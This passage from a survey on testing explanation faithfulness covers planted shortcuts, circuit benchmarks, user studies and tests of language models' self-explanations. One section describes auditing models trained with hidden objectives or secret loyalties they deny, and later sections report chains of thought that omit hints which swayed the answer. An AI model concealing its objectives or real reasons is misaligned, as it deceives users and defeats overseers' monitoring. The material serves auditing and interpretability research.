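They also tested two-stage models like that of Ju and colleagues, which classify a review from a selection of its words. They trained these models to select between 7% and 15% of the words. When all articles carried the label, the selections were almost as good as possible. Small selections consisted mostly of articles, and larger ones included nearly all of them. The one exception was a model trained to select the smallest share of words, which tended to select the first few words of a review. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of the review carried the label. One type of model then often selected useless articles from the other half and missed some of the informative ones. Its classifier can't have used words outside the selection, but the selection doesn't show which of the selected words it did use.

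### Answers taken from a document

Tests with invented tokens differ greatly from what people now do with language models, such as asking questions about a document. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, created document-based tests in which the reason for an answer is known, without training a model. They gave models short documents that contradicted what the models had memorised. For example, a model might know that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, while the document places it in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the document, and if it answers "Newport", it relied on memory.

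They also tested documents about something else that contained a wrong answer, and pairs of documents with different answers. The models were five open language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues compared feature ablation (replacing one token at a time with padding), integrated gradients, the attention of one component in the last layer, and a new method called MechLight. MechLight looks through all the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and scores each by

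contribution to the context answer − contribution to the remembered answer

It picks the head that most favours the answer the model gave and displays that head's attention as highlights.

To test whether highlights reveal the source of an answer, the researchers measured how much the five highest scores in the document reduce uncertainty about whether the model used it. For a single contradictory document, feature ablation reduced the uncertainty by about 20%, MechLight by 16.5%, and integrated gradients and last-layer attention by only about 9% each. When the model had to choose between two documents, MechLight reduced the uncertainty about which one it used by 24.9% and feature ablation by 17.9%, so in both tests even the best highlights left most of the uncertainty unresolved.

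All the methods were also biased towards one position when the documents were long. Feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the document nearer the question, while the two attention methods favoured the earlier one. The biases persisted when Sun and colleagues swapped the documents. Part of the effect may arise because the models give more weight to some positions, but two opposite biases can't both accurately describe the same model.

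Sun and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that integrated gradients, like last-layer attention, have no value for this purpose. Integrated gradients were second only to MechLight at finding the answer itself in the document. With one contradictory document, the median reciprocal rank of the answer token (1 for first place, ½ for second) was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for feature ablation.

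MechLight also had an advantage over the other methods, which received only the model's answer. It requires the competing answer as well, and it chooses its head according to whether the model used the document or its memory, which is what the highlights are supposed to reveal. The answer key also omits words that the model may well have used. In many of the failures that Sun and colleagues inspected, the highlights fell on names near the answer or on words in the question. If the model used those words to find "Ankara", the highlights were incomplete rather than false.

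### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

In all these tests, the researchers knew what to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the developer's situation with image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10%.

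They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them had heard about the possible shortcuts. The participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for concepts that the researchers had defined (a method called TCAV), the most influential training images, or just the predictions. These were the median ratings:

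| What participants saw | Shortcut model, not warned | Shortcut model, warned | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Only the group with concept scores rejected the shortcut model, and only when warned. Still, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the shortcut model a point lower than people who saw only predictions, and they didn't mark down the sound model. But a neutral rating would probably not stop a faulty model from going into use.

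Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms. When they added a hospital tag to an image, attribution maps often highlighted the tag even if the model did not rely on it. Someone who already suspects the tag may therefore wrongly conclude that the model relies on it. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the tag, as Adebayo and colleagues did to define their models, would show whether it does.

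In a reply titled *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that the explanations contain the information but people can't see it. They trained 100 models with a shortcut and 100 without on simple pictures of shapes, then trained another network to classify explanations by which kind of model had produced them. On explanations from models it had not seen, the network was right 72–83% of the time with attribution maps and 80–89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on images of the affected class that didn't contain the shortcut.

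This shows that the maps differ systematically, but the network had learned from the explanations of 70 models with the same shortcut and 70 without it. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut in one suspect model would not have such a collection.

### Circuits that are known by construction

When researchers plant a word, they know which part of the input drives the prediction, but not what happens inside the model. To know that too, they have to build the mechanism themselves. Poché and colleagues do this on a small scale in Interpreto, which includes hand-built models for classification and text generation. These models are good for catching programming errors, but they can't show that a correctly programmed method finds the reasons behind a trained model's predictions.

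A tool called Tracr can turn a short program into a working transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but most of the resulting weights are zero. To get models with known circuits that look more like trained ones, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained a new network to imitate the program.

Suppose the program triples a number and then adds 2, so the input 1 gives 5. If we run it on 1 but replace the result of the first step with 12, its value for the input 4, the program outputs 14. The researchers make the same swap in the network component that is meant to do the tripling, and train the network to output 14 as well. They also swap the activity of components outside the intended circuit and train the network to keep its output at 5. Gupta and colleagues found that without this second requirement, the network can behave correctly while components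 outside the circuit do part of the computation.

The collection contains 86 small transformers. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods of finding circuits by how well each ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat three of the other methods. It was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the effects of such interventions. The version with plain gradients did poorly. An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and one of the methods it beat here, perhaps because those circuits were incomplete.

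Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits, which serve as the answer key, may not be entirely accurate. When they replaced activity with zeros instead of activity from another input, components outside those circuits sometimes affected the output. However, they also consider zeros an unreliable replacement.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a larger benchmark that mostly uses ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Mueller and colleagues also trained one model with a known circuit for the last task, and only this model has a true answer key. For the others, the benchmark scores a circuit by intervention.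 It replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit with activity from a different input and computes

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer for the original input to the right answer for the other one. A value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the full model's preference exactly.

The benchmark computes f for circuits of ten sizes and summarises the curve of f against size in two ways. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve (higher is better), and the *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1 (0 is best). CPR rewards components that help the model do the task. CMD is closer to measuring faithfulness because it also penalises a circuit for doing the task better than the full model does.

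Mueller and colleagues found that the best circuits came from gradient-based attribution and from methods that learn which components to switch off. A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer, by changing it inside the model and checking whether the output changes as expected. The best method in this part learned from labelled examples, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's individual neurons for locating variables.

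Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports gains from combining several circuit-finding methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) then took first place for circuits with *Matryoshka Attribution*, which had an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns a ranking of components. It repeatedly chooses a random number of components to keep, replaces the rest, and adjusts the ranking so that the model still prefers the original answer.

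That is a large improvement on the benchmark's own measure, but not in faithfulness. Circuits that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits preferred the right answer, on average, more than five times as strongly as the model they came from, so their average CMD must be at least 4.6. A random ranking would have a CMD of about 0.75, if its CPR is about 0.25 as Arora and colleagues estimate.

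Arora and colleagues recognise that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. They propose a measure that counts how often the circuit still prefers the original answer and gives more weight to small circuits. Their method also did well on this measure, which is better evidence that it finds the components needed for the task.

### Finding a hidden behaviour

Researchers can plant a whole pattern of behaviour in a large language model and ask investigators to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data.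 The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. Because the successful teams had several kinds of access, their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools on 56 language models, each of which has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that the models don't admit to when asked. An AI agent investigates the models using different sets of tools. Some tools that produced good evidence when tested alone did not help the agent find the behaviour. Tools that examine internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only the model's outputs, especially those that have other language models write varied prompts for the suspect model. An explanation method that scores well may therefore still not help an investigator, who also has to decide where to apply it and recognise what it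 has found.

### Are planted reasons too simple?

One objection to these tests is that planted reasons are simpler than natural ones. The shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues planted always determine the label, while a natural shortcut may be right only 80% of the time and compete with other evidence. Each model in InterpBench runs one small program, whereas a language model does many things at once.

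*AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attribution methods on fully synthetic data and networks, defends this primitive setting as necessary for a controlled experiment, to be run before a method goes into use. Gupta and colleagues make the stronger claim that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model won't find it in a large one.

This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a method that fails on an artificial model may still work on the model a developer cares about. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their training left the models with very small gradients, which may be why some gradient-based methods failed. Ordinary models may not have this problem. The L2 norm of the gradient missed many planted words in an LSTM but found nearly all of them in BERT, a larger and more complicated network. Failure on one artificial model therefore shows only that a method isn't reliable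 everywhere. Success doesn't transfer reliably either, since performance dropped when the shortcut was two tokens instead of one.

Making the planted reason more natural also makes the answer key less exact. In Zhou and colleagues' design, the cue should get all the attribution when r = 0.5, because nothing else predicts the label. If r = 0.8, the original content is informative again and the model may use both. Zhou and colleagues show that, by the Shapley value, the cue's share for a near-perfect model must be at least

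1.5 − r = 0.7

but any share from 0.7 to 1 is acceptable, and other definitions of attribution would allow other ranges. The key is exact only because the researchers have removed every other reason.

Planted reasons are most useful when they closely match the developer's own case. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train a version of their model that is guaranteed to use a known cue and check that their chosen method highlights it. A developer who suspects a BERT classifier relies on ratings in reviews could plant a two-token shortcut in the same reviews, fine-tune the same kind of model, and see which method and settings find the shortcut.

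## Studies with human users and annotators

An explanation method can find a planted cue and still not help the developer who reads its output. To learn what people get from explanations, researchers compare the explanations with words that annotators marked, ask participants to predict the model's output, or have participants do a task with the model's help. These designs measure different things, and none measures faithfulness directly.

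### Agreement with words that people marked

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues measure agreement both by phrase and by token. For phrases, they use intersection-over-union (IOU), a measure from computer vision:

IOU = tokens in both phrases / tokens in either phrase

A phrase in the explanation counts as a match if its IOU with one of the annotators' phrases is above 0.5. Precision is the share of the explanation's phrases that match, recall is the share of the annotators' phrases that it found, and F1 combines the two:

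F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Token F1 uses the same formula but counts single tokens.

Suppose an annotator marks "outstanding acting abilities" and "depth of the characters" in a positive film review, seven tokens in all, and an explanation marks "outstanding acting" and "characters". The intersection over union (IOU) is 2/3 for the first phrase, which counts as a match, and 1/4 for the second, which does not. Phrase precision and recall are therefore both 1/2, and the phrase F1 is 0.5. All three of the explanation's tokens are among the annotator's seven, so token precision is 1, token recall is 3/7 and the token F1 is 0.6.

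If the classifier called the review positive only because it contains "7/10", a faithful explanation marks the rating alone and scores 0 on both measures. That score is appropriate because the model was right for a reason the annotator would not accept, and comparing its reasons with human ones should expose that. But someone who sees only a low score can't tell whether the explanation is wrong about the model or the model relied on a bad reason. Low agreement can therefore reveal shortcuts only after other tests have shown that the explanation is faithful.

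The annotators' marks also depend on who makes them and what instructions they follow. Individual annotators' token F1 against the reference marks averaged 0.87 on a fact-checking dataset but only 0.62 on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. In e-SNLI, when the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, annotators could mark words only in the second, so a faithful explanation of a model that compared both sentences would lose points. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between overlap with human highlights and their own faithfulness score.

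### Predicting what the model will do

If an explanation helps someone understand a model, that person should be better at predicting its output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this *simulatability* in two ways:

- In *forward simulation*, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They went back to the same examples, now with explanations, and predicted the same new inputs again.
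- In *counterfactual simulation*, they saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction, and had to predict the output for an edited version. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

In the forward test, participants saw no explanations for the new inputs, because some explanations reveal the model's prediction. LIME, for instance, displays a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true label.

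They collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified sentences from film reviews and predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, they tested Anchor, which finds words that almost guarantee the prediction when present; Decision Boundary, which shows a series of edits that reverse the prediction; Prototype, a separate model that classifies a text by its similarity to a known example; and a combination of all four methods. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

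| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combination | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

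Only two of the twenty changes are significant at the 5% level, and we would expect about one by chance even if no explanation helped. But the intervals are so wide that most methods could still have a useful effect of five or even ten points on film reviews. The study shows that there was no good evidence of a benefit for text, but it doesn't rule one out.

One of the failures suggests that the explanations lacked information about how edits would change the prediction. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the prediction became negative. Anchor's rule covers only texts that contain "bittersweet", so it gave participants no basis for predicting the model's output on the edited version. Across all the methods, 7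 of 13 answers for this sentence were correct.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reason for a prediction. These ratings did not detectably predict whether participants would correctly predict the model's output on the edited input. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. Ratings of explanations are therefore a poor substitute for testing how well people can use them.

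### Editing a review to change the prediction

Predicting a model's output may be too hard a test after a few examples. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, added an easier one, in which participants edited hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident without changing the experience that the review described. The classifiers judged whether reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people are right only about 60% of the time and BERT 89.8%. The 173 participants could try out edits and watch the prediction change. They saw explanations during 20 training reviews but not during 10 test reviews. These are the results for BERT, in percent:

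| Explanation during training | Predicted BERT's output correctly | Reversed the prediction, training | Reversed the prediction, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Word weights from a linear model | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a list of cue words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation significantly improved participants' predictions of BERT's output. Integrated gradients helped participants with editing, but only while they could see the explanations. The clear success was the method in the last row. Arora and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other reviews, then gave participants its word weights and the 20 strongest words for each label. A general list of words is probably easier to remember and reuse than highlights on one review.

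### What successful prediction shows about faithfulness

People who can predict or steer a model after seeing explanations have learned something true about how its output depends on its input, but not necessarily how it computes that output. The most helpful explanation of BERT came from a second model, which only adds up word weights but agreed with BERT on 88.2% of reviews. Participants learned which words BERT responds to, but nothing about how it combines them. Their success would prove the explanation faithful only under the model assumption, that two models with the same predictions compute them in the same way. The clock and pizza networks are evidence against this assumption.

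When explanations fail to help participants, the result is just as hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues also tested a linear classifier, whose word weights are a complete and exact account of how it scores a review. Participants predicted its output correctly 54.5% of the time with the weights as explanations and 53.1% of the time without them. The gain was small because people can't add up dozens of small numbers while reading, not because the weights were unfaithful.

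An explanation may even help people predict a model when its faithfulness is in doubt. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked whether language models' explanations of their own answers are useful even if they are not strictly faithful. Participants saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a variation on that question. Their predictions were more accurate when they also saw GPT-4's explanation of the original answer. (Replacing the participants with another language model makes such tests cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that it can bypass the explanation.)

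### Doing a task with the model's help

Most users want to make a good decision rather than predict a model's output, and many studies measure whether explanations help them do so. Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show why this can't test faithfulness. The system highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those predictions and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what influenced the prediction. Explanations will produce the same benefit whenever they look more convincing for correct predictions than for incorrect ones.

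The imaginary system in effect tells users when to trust the model, which a confidence score can do more simply. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore compared explanations with confidence scores alone. They also corrected a flaw in earlier work, where the model was far more accurate than its users. In one earlier study of fake reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so decisions would have been more accurate without the people.

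Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from a law-school admission test, and kept about 100 in each condition. On beer reviews, people who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people working alone. People who also saw LIME highlights for the recommended label were right 88% of the time. No explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task over showing the recommendation and confidence alone.

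The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong, although on book reviews it helped in both cases. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote the explanations, including arguments for wrong answers, so they had no connection to the model's computation. They still lowered accuracy when the model was wrong, which shows that a plausible argument alone can mislead people.

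### Contracts and fact-checking

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, object that many such studies use tasks people don't need help with. They checked 53 datasets for a real application, realistic inputs, enough difficulty and some risk from mistakes, and recommended only 4. Short product reviews are unsuitable because people can judge them quickly and confidently without a model.

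In one study, people with legal or administrative training had to check claims about non-disclosure agreements within seven minutes. They could see the model's prediction and confidence when they made a first decision. Some then saw highlights or the most influential training examples and decided again. Participants did worse than the model alone by 10.7 points of F1 without explanations, 9.6 with highlights and 10.0 with training examples, so the explanations made almost no difference. When the model was wrong, participants were right 26.9% of the time without explanations and 14.8% with highlights. The model made few mistakes, and these percentages fit 7 of 26 answers and 4 of 27, which are too few to conclude that highlights made people over-rely on the model.

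In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 participants eight claims each. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty and two source documents that participants could open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

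Participants used correct verdicts 73% of the time and incorrect ones 36% of the time, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either rate. They reported relying on the evidence in 67.8% of decisions and on the explanation in 51.8%. People read less when they had explanations. Participants without them opened every document 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence lets people evaluate a verdict whatever the explanation. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved their decisions.

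### How people read interpretability tools

Explanations are useful when people read them as intended, but people often don't. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that the length of a word and of its sentence affected how important people took the word to be, even though the saliency map explicitly showed the word's importance score. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that the shading of adjacent words also changed these judgements. People can therefore misread a saliency map even when it is faithful to the model.

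Training in machine learning only partly protects people from misreading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model of census incomes with six common problems to find. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, to imitate missing values filled in with the average, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age. Some participants used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so users can inspect the curves directly.

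On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Four noticed the problem with age. Another saw the peak at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

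Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations about as reasonable as the others did and were about as willing to put the model into use. Across all groups, roughly two thirds considered the model ready for use. Every group had a tool, so we can't tell how much of this trust came from the tools. The study also used tabular data rather than text, though SHAP is common for both.

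### When usefulness is the goal

Bansal and colleagues would reply that researchers should measure people's decisions, because helping people decide is one of the main reasons for explaining predictions. They add that substitute tasks, such as predicting the model's output, can favour the wrong explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that usefulness matters for some purposes and object only to using it as evidence of faithfulness. Sun treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as complementary, with none sufficient alone.

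For many purposes, this view is right. In a small follow-up by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, participants checked contract claims that the model had probably got wrong. Highlights often helped them find the relevant passage, even though the model had drawn the wrong conclusion. Someone checking a contract needs that passage, whether or not the model used it. A search for words shared by the claim and the contract might help as much, and the researchers suggest it as a baseline for future studies.

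An explanation can be faithful and still not help its users. The curve with the peak at 38 accurately represented the model, but most of the data scientists missed the problem. The exact weights of the linear classifier did not help people predict its output. Developers who choose an explanation method only for its faithfulness may end up with one that people can't use.

But some questions are about the model itself, such as whether a classifier relies on a hospital's tag or a lender's model relies on an applicant's sex. A false answer to such a question is useless, even if the system giving it improves users' decisions. Unfaithful explanations can also stop helping. The punctuation system helps only while its highlights track the model's mistakes, and users who take the highlights for the model's reasons have no way of noticing when the highlights stop doing so.

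## Tests of explanations that language models write themselves

Chat model users rarely see a saliency map. If they want to know why the model gave an answer, they ask it, and it writes a reason. This *self-explanation* can follow the answer or take the form of a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that many models write before answering.

Tests that remove parts of the input don't work for explanations that a model writes itself, because these can refer to things that aren't in the input, such as a rule of arithmetic. The model may also have produced the explanation separately from the answer, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a classifier with its own text generator.

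Researchers check self-explanations against the model's behaviour. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) distinguish *explanatory* faithfulness, their term for faithfulness in the usual sense, from *causal* faithfulness, which also requires that the answer depended on the explanation's text. A reason written after the answer can be faithful only in the explanatory sense. Even a chain of thought that shapes the answer can leave out what mattered most.

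### Inserting a word that changes the answer

If adding a word to the input changes a model's answer, that word influenced the new answer, and a faithful explanation should presumably mention it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They trained T5, a small language model by current standards, to answer questions and explain its answers, using human-written explanations. They then used a second model to search for short insertions that would change the answer.

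In one example from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony. The second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" (the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second) and explained, "Not all men are tall." The test then goes as follows:

1. Insert "blue", so that the second sentence becomes "A tall person in a blue suit."
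2. Run the model again. It now answers "contradiction", as it should, since the suit is black.
3. Look for "blue" in the new explanation. The model wrote "A man is not a tall person", so the explanation fails.

An insertion can also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the text. If inserting "blue" led the model to treat "tall" as the point of conflict, an explanation that cited only "tall" would give the immediate reason for the answer but omit what triggered it. Atanasova and colleagues expected such cases to be rare and argued that an explanation should mention the insertion anyway.

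For one model design, the search found an insertion that changed the answer in 67.31% of e-SNLI examples, and the explanation left out the inserted word in 55.03% of those. The test thus found an unfaithful explanation for about 37% of all examples (0.6731 × 0.5503). The highest figures on two sets of common-sense problems, CoS-E and ComVE, were 59% and 52%. These are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, because a longer search would find more failures and the test covers only explanations of the changed answers. Models that answered and explained in one step were not consistently better or worse than pairs of separate models for the two jobs.

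Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the stated reason is enough for the answer. In one case, the model explained a "neutral" answer by saying that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The researchers turned this explanation into a new input, with "People are talking" as the first sentence and "They are having a chat" as the second, and the model answered that the first implies the second. The test exposed up to 9.7% of explanations on e-SNLI and 40.3% on ComVE as unfaithful. It works only on explanations that follow a fixed pattern, and the researchers could not build a version for CoS-E.

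Siegel and colleagues found two faults in the insertion test. A model can pass it by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since no inserted word would then be missing. The test also registers only a change in the top answer, so a shift in probability from 49% to 51% can count while one from 1% to 49% does not. They therefore measured the size of the shift between the probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the insertion:

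distance = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over the possible answers *y*

The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the input no longer helps, because such an explanation mentions words that barely affect the prediction as often as words that change it a lot.

For example, a text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model must judge whether the man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, gave "entailment" (yes) a probability of 0.2% and "neutral" 99.8%. Changing "building" to "greyish building" shifted these to 93.8% and 6.1%, so the distance between the two predictions was ½ × (0.936 + 0.937) ≈ 0.94. The new explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour. Few people would have guessed that the colour mattered, so researchers have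 to try out words rather than pick those that look important.

The two ways of scoring can lead to opposite conclusions. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when it explained its answers afterwards:

| Measure | e-SNLI | ECQA (common-sense questions) | ComVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations that left out a word that changed the answer | 29.3% | 24.1% | 70.0% |
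| Correlation between a word's effect and its mention | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |

The explanations on ECQA left out the fewest decisive words, but they repeated so much of the question that mentioning a word was almost no evidence of its influence.

The "greyish" example comes from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 75 models. The paper also identifies a weakness in the correlation, which is that it depends on how often insertions change the answer. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the words that change the answer and 20% of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation between change and mention is 0.6. If only 1.4% do, as for Qwen 2.5 on ComVE, it is about 0.17, although the explanations are equally informative. Siegel and colleagues therefore asked for explanations at several lengths and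 plotted the mention rate for words that change the answer against the rate for words that don't. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect. In the example, it would be 0.8 in both cases.

On this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family, and faithfulness rose with accuracy. But the tasks were ordinary common-sense problems, and when a model gets such a problem right, its real reason is probably also the one that sounds good. Siegel and colleagues warn that their results may overestimate faithfulness in cases where a model has reasons that people would disapprove of.

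The simple count can still mislead when few answers change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a version of it for models that process images, subtracting from 1 the share of all examples in which the answer changed but the explanation didn't mention the change to the input. If only 2% of answers change, a model that never mentions the input change scores 98%. The paper therefore also reports how often the explanation mentions the input change when the answer changes.

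### Adding a cue that the model might not admit to

Turpin and colleagues (2023) used cues that matter more in practice than a random adjective, such as a remark that suggests a particular answer, and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test before criticising it. They gave three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint towards an answer the model had not chosen. The hint was a sentence about what a Stanford professor thinks, metadata containing the answer, or black squares marking the suggested option. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In every setting,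 at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint, and almost all left it out when it was metadata or black squares. For two larger models, the lowest share that did not mention the hint was 65%.

Another language model classified whether each text mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. For every 100 mentions it reported, there were therefore about 116 real ones (36 / 0.31), so the overall rate may be about right, but the label for any single text is unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their later analyses on texts that contained no hint words, and their conclusions held.

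More recent models mention the influence of hints more often, though not always in the text that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. These models write a long thinking text, then a separate answer for the user.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
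| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Acknowledgements of the hint appeared in the thinking text in almost 88% of cases, but in the answer in about a third. The rates varied widely between models and types of hint, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object that a short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out the hint may make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. They support this with two experiments.

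In the first, they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. If *n* responses switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses out of *n*. With the professor's opinion, this rose to almost 0.9 for one model at *k* = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. With the metadata or the squares, it hardly rose for any of the three.

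Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, arguing that more attempts would not help if the model were truly unfaithful. This is unconvincing because different base rates are enough to explain the different curves. If each response had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%, whatever the reason the other responses omitted it. With a 0.1% chance per response, it would be under 2%, and the curve would look flat. Users also normally read one response rather than 16.

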